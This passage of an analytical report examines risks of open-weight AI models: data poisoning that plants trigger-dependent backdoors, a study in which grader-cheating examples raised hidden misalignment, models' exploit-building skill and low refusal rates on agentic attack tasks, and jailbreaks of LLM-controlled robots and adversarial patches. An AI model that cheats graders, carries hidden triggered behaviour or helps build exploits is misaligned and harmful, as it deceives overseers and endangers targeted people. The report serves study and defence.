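where P is the number of poisoned examples, C is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give a strength of about 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 76%. The researchers chose those constants for illustration, so the match with the experiment doesn't prove the explanation, but it does show how clean data could make a backdoor stronger.

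The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of cheating on small tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on those examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the data was cheating examples and the rest was honest answers under a normal instruction, the figure was 15.7%. Under the normal instruction it was only 4.5%, so a routine safety test would probably have missed the change.

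These were small models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves. The clean data usually had to resemble the poisoned data closely, and replacing the clean number lists with general instructions removed the German entirely. Qwen3-8B also needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. But a firm that fine-tunes an agent might meet these conditions by accident. If the joinery firm bought a set of recorded invoice tasks and mixed it with its own, the firm's own invoices would be the kind of clean data that strengthens the effect.

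A model can also be poisoned by accident. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. Clarke and colleagues warn that if one of those specialised models has an unwanted behaviour, the new model might learn to show it only in that specialist's field. An outsider who discovered the behaviour could easily mistake it for sabotage, and there is similar uncertainty about Qwen's upload.

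### What a closed model's customer can check

A closed model could contain a backdoor too, and its customers have fewer ways to look for one. They can't examine the weights or activations, and they normally don't learn what data the provider used. They can send test requests, but the provider may replace the model afterwards. Cohere's post likewise describes the closed service as a black box whose customers have to take the vendor at its word.

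The joinery firm could apply all three limits to an agent that runs on a closed model, because they are part of the firm's own harness and network. But the default block would have to allow connections to the provider, which would receive everything the model reads. The provider would be responsible for preventing leaks of that data, and the firm could rely only on a contract.

Customers of a closed model have a simpler supply chain. They get the model directly from a known company, not through a third party's compressed copy, and that company can look for odd behaviour across all its customers and correct it for everyone. Alibaba could publish corrected weights for Flash-Next, but each self-hosting operator would have to install them.

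When an operator hosts an open-weight model itself, it has the advantage that other people can check its suspicions. Cohere published its trace, the exact tokens and a script, so anyone with enough hardware could run the same weights and dispute its conclusions, as several people did within hours. A customer of a closed model who saw one strange tool call in 100,000 could publish the log, but only the provider could examine the model.

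## How much open weights add to misuse by agents

The joinery firm can limit what its own agent does, but it has no control over an agent that a criminal runs. Criminals had AI models and hacking tools before any particular model came out, and they would still have them if its developer had kept the weights private. The marginal risk of an open release is the harm it adds beyond what closed models, older open-weight models and ordinary tools already allow:

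marginal risk = expected harm with the weights public − expected harm with the weights private

Suppose criminals using existing tools steal £10 million a year from small firms, and a newly published model raises that to £12 million. The model's marginal risk is £2 million a year. If another developer would have published an equally capable model three months later, this release is responsible for only three months of the increase, or £500,000. If firms also used the model to prevent £600,000 of theft in those three months, the release would have reduced total harm.

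Nobody can fill in these figures for a real model, but researchers can compare a new model's skill with that of its alternatives and look for a change in the number of attacks. Most of the useful evidence of this kind is about cyberattacks.

### GLM-5.3 and the models before it

GLM-5.3 is a good test case because its weights have been public since 28 August 2026 and several organisations have measured what it can do. Fasano and colleagues tested it for Anthropic on ExploitBench, the set of known flaws in the Chrome browser. *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético* (Blanco, 2026), an article for the hosting company Donweb, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%). Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). The difference of six could easily be chance.

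Anthropic also drew 100 tasks at random from one of its own benchmarks and measured how often each model took full control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is a better measure of marginal risk than the one with Mythos Preview, because anyone could already download GLM-5.2.

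In another trial, by Anthropic, an expert worked with GLM-5.3 for a day but gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a similar page that worked against Firefox. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to put such a page online and get people to visit it. Because an expert ran Anthropic's trial, it also doesn't show what a beginner could do.

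GLM-5.3 found many planted flaws with the help of memorised code, and Pogorelec notes that cutting off internet access does not remove that memory. But memory of a correct version can't explain the discovery of browser flaws that nobody had yet fixed.

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to Blanco, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks and placed it about four months behind the best US models. That gap is consistent with Anthropic's comparison, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai,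 but CAISI and the Japanese institute do not.

These results show that GLM-5.3 was a large improvement on earlier open-weight models, but not how much it added to what criminals could do, because criminals can also use closed models. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, but by August anyone could pay to use Fable 5, which scored higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. A criminal who used Fable 5 would have had to get past Anthropic's filters and avoid an account ban. GLM-5.3 therefore added most for criminals who couldn't do that, or who didn't want a provider to see what they were doing.

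### How often GLM-5.2 refused

Comparisons of models' skill usually don't account for refusals. CAISI measured the abilities of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with their system-level safeguards switched off. That version of GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but a criminal with an ordinary account can't use it, so the weaker GLM-5.2 might be more useful to them.

CAISI tested refusals separately, with the safeguards on. The non-profit SaferAI ran its own tests of GLM-5.2, which are described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

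| Tester | Requests | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 30 single requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose | Refused most |
| CAISI | 10 agent tasks, each to build an exploit in up to 300 turns | Refused none |
| CAISI | Sensitive questions about biology | Answered more often than the US models tested, but less often than other Chinese models |
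| SaferAI | Offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both harmful and legitimate uses | Refused none |

The first two rows look inconsistent because the requests differ in how much they reveal about the user's purpose. Each of the 30 single requests stated a bad purpose. The agent tasks involved technical work with no stated motive, and a security company might request the same work to test its own product. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse users who say they have a criminal purpose, but few criminals would need to say so.

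Claude Opus 4.7 was at the other extreme. It refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber tests.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without any provider's filters, as a criminal who self-hosts would. GLM-5.2 still refused some requests, but those refusals offer little protection because people who hold the weights can remove them. Anthropic's researchers also found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to defeat. Blanco cites The Decoder's caution that no code ran in Anthropic's test, so it measured whether GLM-5.3 would help, not whether that help would have led to a successful attack.

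Criminals can also get past some closed models' refusals. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that bypass almost any refusal in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an agent's attack may take hundreds of turns, and each gives the provider another chance to notice and respond. A closed model that sometimes complies with harmful requests is therefore less useful for a long attack than for a single question.

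### The record of real attacks

On 6 October, more than five weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert argued that there was little public sign of any change. He wrote that people who warned about open weights had in effect predicted unprecedented harm, and that this prediction looked likely to be wrong. He thought that even if Mythos had leaked in April, there would have been more attacks of familiar kinds but no sudden increase in danger. Blanco, writing a day later, also knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3.

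Lambert's observation about September was fair, but it is weak evidence about April. When GLM-5.3 came out, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities for almost five months, so attackers with GLM-5.3 faced better-protected software than attackers with a leaked Mythos would have faced in April.

In a later post, Lambert quoted Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into criminals' hands. Anthropic had written only that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe", and had set no date. So a quiet month counts against Wiblin's forecast more than against Anthropic's. Lambert said he had a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that a real answer would take years.

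At the end of October, after a run of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October", Lambert still mostly stood by his argument but wrote that he was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. Disclosures are an ambiguous sign, however, because the person who found the flaw was often a defender who wanted to fix it.

Reports from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyber defence, came closer to counting attacks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that software makers had issued record numbers of fixes since June, but that nobody had yet observed a similar rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. Martin (2026),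 in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in step with the discovery of flaws.

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This may not contradict its earlier statement, because AI-assisted attacks could rise while the total changed little, and victims take time to notice and report a break-in. But the rise had begun in the same month that Lambert saw little change, so the lack of public reports in early October was not good evidence that nothing was happening.

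The attackers used what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, which security companies built to test their clients' defences and criminals now use to attack other networks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, names Artex as the framework getting the most attention and says it was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that the agents tried internet-facing services in quick succession. Some attacks disabled services, while others gave the attackers a foothold that an agent or a person could use later.

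According to the NCSC, attackers' costs have fallen largely because these frameworks are widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to models that run on somebody else's machines, often through stolen or fake accounts. If open-weight models had not existed, some of these attackers would have bought resold access and carried out their attacks anyway. The statement therefore supports the view that open weights contribute to the rise, but it doesn't show how much they add.

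The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. This fits Lambert's expectation of more attacks but no new kind of attack. But more attacks do more harm, even when the method is old. If an agent lets one criminal try 500 small firms in a week instead of 20, the joinery firm is in greater danger. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change what they want.

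### Why investigators can rarely name the model

If a criminal broke into the joinery firm with the help of a closed model, the provider could search its logs for the firm's internet address and find the account, the instructions and the agent's next target. If the criminal self-hosted an open-weight model instead, any such records would be on the criminal's own server.

The firm's computers would record the attacker's connections and the commands that ran. Those traces might reveal the harness, since each harness tends to call its tools in a recognisable way. They are less useful for identifying the model, because the same harness can run many models, which may all call the same standard scanning program. Investigators might learn which model it was if they seized the server or if a gang member talked.

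Providers of closed models can trace attacks through their logs, which affects the public record. Lambert pointed out that the known AI-assisted attacks mostly involved closed models. Suppose criminals carried out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open-weight ones. If providers traced 30 of the closed-model attacks and investigators traced 2 of the open-weight ones, about 94% of the identified attacks would involve closed models. That would fit Lambert's observation even though criminals used open-weight models in half of the attacks.

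Critics of open weights face the same difficulty. They can't attribute a rise in attacks after 28 August to GLM-5.3, because other things changed at about the same time. Attackers adopted Artex, closed models improved, and anyone could learn from October's disclosures where to look for flaws. Organisations may also have become more likely to recognise an AI-assisted attack and report it.

The lack of logs may be a large part of what open weights add to misuse. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, a blog post from June, argues that attackers had avoided the best closed models partly because a provider could later expose their methods and targets. An illegal reseller can hide a criminal's name from the provider, but the provider still receives the requests, whereas no outsider receives requests sent to GLM-5.2 on a private server. On this view, an open-weight model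 can increase misuse even if it is less capable than the closed models a criminal could already reach.

Saxe offers little direct evidence that logs had deterred attackers, saying only that they seem to have. One reader replied that he was surprised criminals had not made more use of DeepSeek's V4 models, which were already very capable. He suggested that large models were hard to set up and that hosting companies might monitor their customers. Saxe expects a black market to serve open-weight models to criminals who can't run them themselves.

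Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that people in Russian-language hacker forums were already discussing how to use GLM-5.2 for attacks. These discussions suggest interest but don't show that anyone succeeded.

### Whether defenders gain more

An open-weight model can help a defender as easily as an attacker. According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue of Hugging Face says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

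Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, agrees with Papadatos that attackers have the advantage for now. He argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow as automated defences struggled to keep up. One reason is that mistakes have worse consequences for defenders. A criminal whose agent crashes the server it is attacking can try another server, but a hospital's defensive agent may interrupt somebody's treatment if it disconnects the wrong machine, so the hospital will want a person to approve each step.

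Defenders do better at finding and fixing flaws before an attack. Horne said that large technology companies were now fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in one month. Saxe argues that defenders have fixed the flaws they found with advanced closed models far faster than attackers have exploited new ones. He would therefore give defenders wide access to those models, even if some attackers also gained access.

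However, if defenders did most of the work with closed models, this success is weak evidence that open weights help them. The benefit of a release, like its harm, should be measured against what people could already do without it. A security team that can already use a suitable closed model gains only privacy, independence or a lower price from GLM-5.3. The gain is much larger for a team whose requests closed models refuse, as happened to Hugging Face, unless it can join a provider's programme for verified defenders.

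The release lag, which AISI put at 4 to 7 months for cyber skills in July, gives defenders time if they get the closed model first. A particular organisation is ready when

time to find the flaw + time to write the fix + time to install it < release lag

Suppose a software company uses a new closed model to find a flaw within a month and needs another month to fix it. The joinery firm's office computer installs updates within a week, so the firm is protected after about nine weeks, long before an equally capable open-weight model appears. A hospital that takes six months to install the same update isn't protected until eight months have passed. Criminals with the open-weight model could exploit the flaw there for one to four months.

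Publishing the fix can make the hospital's position worse, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what was wrong. Blanco reports that Anthropic's researchers spent $20.40 having GLM-5.3 build a working exploit for one publicly known flaw. At that price, a criminal could afford to attempt an exploit for every recent update and try it against organisations that have not installed the update. A cheap open-weight model probably adds most to the existing danger through attacks like these, which fits the NCSC's finding that attackers are exploiting old weaknesses.

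The lag also can't protect an organisation from criminals who get access to a closed model during those months. On 1 December the NCSC said that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI has built, which has no deliberately planted flaw, and called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports the NCSC's advice to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. If the two models are closed, as the leaders in AISI's tests had always been up to July, and the lag stays the same, open-weight equivalents would appear between April and July 2027, counting from the announcement.

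### Fraud and biology

The reasoning applies only partly to fraud. Older open-weight models can already write a convincing email from a timber merchant, so a model that writes slightly better adds little. But Saxe expects retrained open-weight agents to run romance and investment scams for weeks, in natural local language and with hardly any supervision. Self-hosting clearly helps the criminal here, because a provider that saw the same script in thousands of conversations could close the account. The time to patch helps less, because a software update can't make the joinery firm's owner better at spotting deception, so the firm would have to rely on its telephone check.

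The lack of known attacks is less reassuring for biology than for cybersecurity. Cyberattacks are common enough that a change in their number might show up within months, whereas a single biological attack could do enough harm to outweigh many years without one. The comparison with closed models is also less favourable to open weights here, because GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than the US models did. But CAISI scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so its results can't show how much the answers would help somebody in a laboratory.

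## Open-weight models in robots and other machines

The joinery firm's invoice agent can lose money, but it can't injure anyone. Suppose the firm also uses an open-weight model to control a robot arm that lifts boards off a conveyor and stacks them on a trolley. A mistake could now break somebody's wrist, and a check such as phoning the timber merchant would not prevent it.

### How a picture becomes a movement

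The arm runs on a vision-language-action model. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from the internet to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the result as a model that chooses

[a₁, a₂, …, a_H] given (camera images, instruction, joint positions)

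where each a is one small movement and H is the number of movements planned at once, known as a chunk.

To stack a board, the model cuts the camera image into small squares and converts each one into a list of numbers. It also splits the instruction "stack the boards on the trolley" into pieces, converts those into lists of numbers, and adds the current angle of every joint. It then processes all of this together and produces the movements in one of two main ways.

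Some models generate movements as tokens, as if they were words. OpenVLA, an early open-weight model, divides the range of each movement into 256 steps. If the gripper can move up to 5 centimetres either way in one action, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. A typical action has seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. At 50 actions a second, the model would have to generate 350 tokens a second, one after another. Kadam and Parsa note that this method is slow and works poorly for fast, delicate movements, though newer versions compress the tokens.

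Other models produce the whole chunk at once as continuous numbers. The method that Kadam and Parsa call the current default among leading systems is flow matching. In training, the software mixes a demonstrated movement with random noise:

x = (1 − t) × noise + t × demonstrated movement

Here t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the real movement). The network is given x and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, the network starts from pure noise and takes perhaps ten short steps in the direction it predicts, which turns 350 random numbers into one second of smooth motion.

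A newer design, the world action model, predicts the next few moments of video as well as the robot's movements. This lets it learn from ordinary videos of people using their hands, which contain no motor commands.

### Delay and distance

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, uses chunks of 50 actions, with each chunk lasting one second. The company's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) gives the delays for a mobile robot that sends its camera images to a separate computer. The model takes 97 milliseconds, the network 21, resizing the image 11 and everything else about 10, for a total of 139. The table shows how far a gripper moving at half a metre a second would travel before a new image could change its course.

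| Set-up | Delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed robot | 108 ms | 5 cm |
| Mobile robot | 139 ms | 7 cm |
| Mobile robot with 200 ms of extra delay | 339 ms | 17 cm |
| GPT-6 Astra, a closed general model | 18.56 s | 9.3 m |

The last delay comes from 虎嗅 (Huxiu), and a robot with that delay would have to stand still between decisions. Even the shorter delays are too long for some corrections. A board that slips out of the gripper falls about 9 centimetres in 139 milliseconds and 56 centimetres in 339. Small control programs in the arm, which run hundreds of times a second, handle the quickest corrections, such as holding a joint steady under load.

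The model's delay also interrupts planned movements. An arm that finishes each chunk of movement and then waits 139 milliseconds for the next one is idle 12% of the time. With 200 milliseconds of extra delay, that rises to 25%. If the arm keeps moving while the model computes, the new chunk may not match the old one, and the arm can jerk dangerously when it switches between them.

Physical Intelligence treats the join between chunks of actions like a missing part of a picture. At 20 milliseconds per action, the arm carries out about seven more actions before a new chunk arrives. The software fixes those seven in advance and has the model fill in the rest to match. In 60 trials across six tasks, the robots worked as fast with 200 milliseconds of extra delay as with none. They could plug in a network cable despite delays of over 300 milliseconds, though during each delay they were following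 a plan based on an old image.

A robot can therefore use a remote server if the server is close. Modal (2026), a cloud company, reports that it runs Physical Intelligence's models for real robots with only 10 to 15 milliseconds of added network delay. It places the processors in the same region as the robots and keeps open a connection that avoids sudden stalls. Modal is describing its own product, but the figure is plausible. A server in Virginia would be harder to use from London, because the round trip through glass fibre alone takes light about 60 milliseconds.

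A lost connection is a bigger problem than a slow one. The joinery firm's arm can stop and wait when it finishes its last chunk of actions, but a harvester in a field with no signal would lose the whole day. Machines that must work without a signal need a model on board, though its weights don't have to be open. In 2025 Google offered a version of its closed Gemini Robotics model that runs entirely on the robot. Kadam and Parsa describe an earlier version that kept the large model in the cloud and a small action module on the robot.

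### From OpenVLA to GR00T 2

Stanford and several other institutions released OpenVLA in June 2024. Its developers reported that it beat RT-2-X, a closed Google model about seven times its size, by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks. The table shows some of the main open releases since then.

| Model | Developer | Weights public | Size and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Stanford and others | June 2024 | 7 billion parameters; 970,000 recorded robot episodes |
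| π0 | Physical Intelligence | February 2025 | About 3 billion parameters; about 10,000 hours of robot data |
| GR00T N1 | NVIDIA | March 2025 | About 2 billion parameters; robot data, human video and 780,000 simulated episodes |
| SmolVLA | Hugging Face | June 2025 | 0.45 billion parameters; 23,000 episodes contributed by hobbyists and researchers |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Xiaomi | August 2026 | Over 100,000 hours of real-world robot data |
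| Praxis-1 | Runway | November 2026 | 27 billion parameters; large-scale video, then robot data |
| GR00T 2 | NVIDIA | Planned for December 2026 | 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 of people using a hand-held gripper and 23,500 of remotely operated robots |

The Xiaomi entries come from TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) and the model's paper, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). Most of these models are far smaller than GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters. Kadam and Parsa find that most of the recent ones have 3 to 7 billion, while a group with fewer than one billion runs on consumer graphics cards. The joinery firm could own everything it needs to run its robot arm, even though it could not afford a server for a large language model.

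Developers do not always release their best models openly. Physical Intelligence published π0 and later π0.5 through its public code repository, openpi, but since October 2026 it has offered its latest models as a cloud service. A firm that wants the newest version again depends on a provider and, like a user of Fable 5, could lose access if the model is withdrawn.

### Adapting a model to a new arm

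A downloaded robot model rarely works immediately, because robot arms differ in their joints, grippers and camera positions. Physical Intelligence warned users of openpi that π0 "may or may not work for you", because the company had developed it for its own robots. An operator usually steers the arm through the task by remote control to record demonstrations, then fine-tunes the model on them, sometimes with a low-rank adapter.

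Robot models commonly learn a task from about 50 demonstrations. DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026) describes a model from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime Research and Ropedia that learned three real tasks this way, including standing a drinks can upright inside a roll of tape. Its main network has only 2 billion parameters, but it performed about as well as π0.5.

NVIDIA reports that GR00T 2 needs far fewer demonstrations. In the company's test on 50 tasks new to the robot, the model succeeded in 40% of attempts on average with no demonstrations, and completed 40 of the tasks at least once. The average rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). Five demonstrations amount to less than three minutes of recording, according to 虎嗅. The model still needed general movement data from the same robot beforehand, so a firm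 with an unusual robot arm would have more work to do than these figures suggest.

GR00T 2 can also learn a task from human demonstrations, without remote-controlled examples of that task. After training this way for a chemistry task, a robot laid and wetted filter paper in a funnel 65% of the time. The joinery firm would be spared recording remote-controlled examples, but at 65% someone would have to watch the arm all day. Even at 95%, an arm that handled 300 boards a day would fail on about 15 of them. GR00T 2 assembled three kinds of toy correctly 97 or 98 times out of 100 when a reasoning model planned and checked its work.

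Closed general models now compete with these specialised ones. On RoboLab-120, an NVIDIA benchmark, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports 46.2% for Praxis-1 and 42.9% for the next-best model, FLUX 3 Action. Chance could explain the difference between those two, even over 1,200 attempts, but not GPT-6 Astra's lead. However, GPT-6 Astra takes 18.56 seconds to respond, which is too slow for a moving conveyor, where Praxis-1 can work. The fast version of GR00T 2 predicts its next movements in about 124 milliseconds, roughly 150 times faster than GPT-6 Astra.

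Anthropic reports a score of 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the two-armed tasks of another benchmark, RoboDojo. On 10 November, Google announced a closed specialist model. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it Google's most capable vision-language-action model. Because developers choose many of the tasks they report, GR00T 2's 95% doesn't show that it would stack boards better than a closed rival.

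An operator can also combine closed and open-weight models. Docca says that AI agents can call GR00T 2's skills in sequence and recover from errors. So the joinery firm could rent a closed model to plan the day's stacking and run the open-weight one on the arm. If the provider withdrew the closed model, the arm could still lift a board when a person told it to.

### What changes when actions are physical

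If an invoice agent pays a timber merchant twice, the firm can ask for its £1,840 back, but it can't undo an injury if a robot arm crushes someone's finger. A harness can hold a payment until the owner approves it, but the owner can't approve each movement of an arm that makes 50 a second. Whether a movement is dangerous also depends on where people are standing.

Small errors also compound. Demonstrations mostly show a task going well, so if the gripper drifts 3 millimetres to the left, the camera shows the model a scene slightly unlike those in its training data. The next movement is then a little worse, which moves the scene further from that data. Chunks help because the model makes about 10 decisions in ten seconds instead of 500. But an arm that carries out a full chunk before the model gets a new camera image may spend a second moving towards a board that somebody has already taken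 away.

Refusal training is of little use in this setting because it teaches a model to refuse in words, and a robot's motors receive only numbers. Fine-tuning for robot control may also have removed the model's ability to write a refusal. In the NEO-VLA experiments, fine-tuning on robot movements alone destroyed the model's ability to understand and write text. The model then succeeded only 10.7% of the time in rearranged scenes, compared with 69.4% when the training mix included other data. A model that keeps its language could still write that a task is unsafe while its action module carries the task out, unless the developer has connected the module to the written output.

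A separate planner could refuse an instruction before the machine moves. But someone who has the weights of the lower-level model can bypass the planner and instruct that model directly.

### Tests with unsafe instructions and altered scenes

Planners can also fail to refuse harmful instructions. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues tested a self-driving model, a wheeled robot that used GPT-4o as its planner, and a commercial robot dog built on GPT-3.5. They used an automated method to search for wording that would get each system to carry out a set of harmful physical tasks. The method often succeeded on every task. Both robots used closed models, so keeping the weights private had not protected them. The models are old, and today's planners may well resist better.

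In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) placed a small coloured patch in OpenVLA's camera view, which reduced its success rate to zero on some simulated tasks. Public weights make research on such attacks easier for both attackers and defenders, because anyone can calculate how the model will react to an image without using a robot.

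Models can fail without any attacker. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) took a standard set of simulated tasks on which leading models scored about 95% and made modest changes, such as moving the camera or starting the arm in a different position. Some scores fell below 30%. The wording of the instructions also had little effect on what the models did, apparently because they had learned to infer the task from the scene. Adding "keep away from the saw" to the instruction would therefore probably do little. NEO-VLA later scored 89.7% on the same test, so better training can fix much of this weakness, at least for the changes the test includes.

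Most of these results come from simulation, and they count failed tasks, most of which would hurt nobody, such as an arm missing a board. More specific safety tests appeared in 2026, including HazardArena and *LIBERO-VIFO*, which examines how capably and safely models follow visual cues. How often a model-controlled robot would injure someone is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on the machinery around the model.

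### Limits outside the model

Engineers who install industrial robots use a safety controller to protect people, rather than relying on the program that plans the movements. This separate, much simpler computer reads laser scanners, door switches and emergency-stop buttons, and can cut power to the motors whatever the main program is doing. The standard ISO 13849 grades these controllers by how often they fail dangerously. Industrial robots are commonly required to meet its performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

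No operator could show by testing that a learned model fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. If a model runs for n hours without a dangerous failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n per hour. To show a rate below one in a million, a single robot arm would have to run for three million hours, or 342 years, without a dangerous failure. The test would have to start again each time the firm fine-tuned the model.

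Engineers can calculate the safeguards instead. Under ISO 13855, the distance between a scanner's detection zone and the moving arm must be at least

distance = K × T + C

where K is the speed of an approaching person, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres a second for someone walking, T is the time the whole system takes to stop, and C is an allowance that includes reaching in with an arm. If the scanner and the arm together take half a second, the firm needs 0.8 metres plus the allowance. If a vision model on a slow connection did the detecting and added 339 milliseconds, the firm would need another 54 centimetres.

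Where people and robots share a space, engineers limit speed and force as well. The energy of a moving object is

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

so an arm and board that together have an effective mass of 12 kilograms carry 1.5 joules at half a metre a second, and a quarter of that at half the speed. A 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization suggests a maximum of about 140 newtons on a trapped hand and 65 on the face. An emergency-stop button adds a manual backup, provided that somebody can reach it.

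All this equipment works the same way whichever weights the arm is running. Even if the joinery firm fine-tuned its model badly, or downloaded a copy that a criminal had tampered with, the arm would still stop when the bookkeeper walked up to it. The arm is better protected here than the invoice agent, which can do harm through its permitted connection to the bank. For a fixed arm with an honest owner, whether the weights are open matters less than the quality of the installation. This is good evidence for Singhal's view that safety is a property of the whole system.

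The installation's safeguards have gaps, however. Force limits assume blunt contact, and a splintered board or a chisel can cut someone at a force that would be harmless from a padded gripper. Before anyone switches a robot on, an engineer assesses the risks of a particular task with particular tools. A general model lets the firm change the task by typing a sentence. If an employee tells the arm to cut the straps on a timber delivery, the old assessment no longer applies, and the safety controller cannot detect this. It also cannot detect a badly balanced stack, which may fall on somebody an hour after the arm has finished.

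The owner can also switch the protections off or never install them. Hobbyists, for example, run small open-weight models on cheap desktop robot arms that have no certified controller. These arms are usually too weak to do much damage, which protects people better than any safety behavior the model learned in training.

### Drones and home robots

Most machine safety relies on stopping the machine, but cutting a drone's power in the air is unsafe because the drone falls. A two-kilogram drone that falls from 30 metres hits the ground with almost 590 joules of energy. A drone can also fly beyond the fences and scanners used to protect people from other machines. Its flight controller can enforce a height limit or keep it away from airports, but an owner can often remove those limits by replacing the software.

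Openness therefore matters more for drones. One model in Kadam and Parsa's survey can steer drones, four-legged robots and cars. With the weights on board, no provider can refuse a dangerous flight, and the drone keeps working without a signal. Still, free autopilot programs could fly a drone to a set of coordinates long before these models existed, so the added risk lies mainly in flights that need the drone to recognise something or respond to what it sees.

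Home robots can stop safely more often, but they work around children, pets and visitors who have had no training, and a kitchen has no room for a 0.8-metre gap. Manufacturers can reduce the danger from collisions by making the robots light and slow, but such robots can't lift much. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

The tasks are less predictable too. Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 model could clean a kitchen it had never seen, and the weights have been public since September 2025. The company also points out that a delay could cause a robot to spill hot coffee in someone's lap instead of handing it to them. A force limit would not prevent the spill, because the cup tips without pressing on anyone. It also would not stop a robot from putting bleach within a child's reach.

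At home, more of the safety therefore has to come from the model's own behaviour, so it matters who can correct that behaviour. A provider that runs the model could fix a fault in every home on the same day, but it would receive video from inside those homes. If families run open-weight models themselves, the video can stay in the house, but a fault can persist until somebody installs a corrected version.

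## What oversight can rest on once weights are public

When a family runs a robot's model at home, or the joinery firm runs its invoice agent on an office computer, no provider can log requests or close an account, but others still have some influence. The developer chooses what the model learns before release, other companies distribute the files and rent out hardware, banks and websites process the agent's actions, and courts and regulators can hold people responsible for the results.

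### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Fine-tuning undoes refusal training easily because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. Data filtering removes the dangerous material before training, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject.

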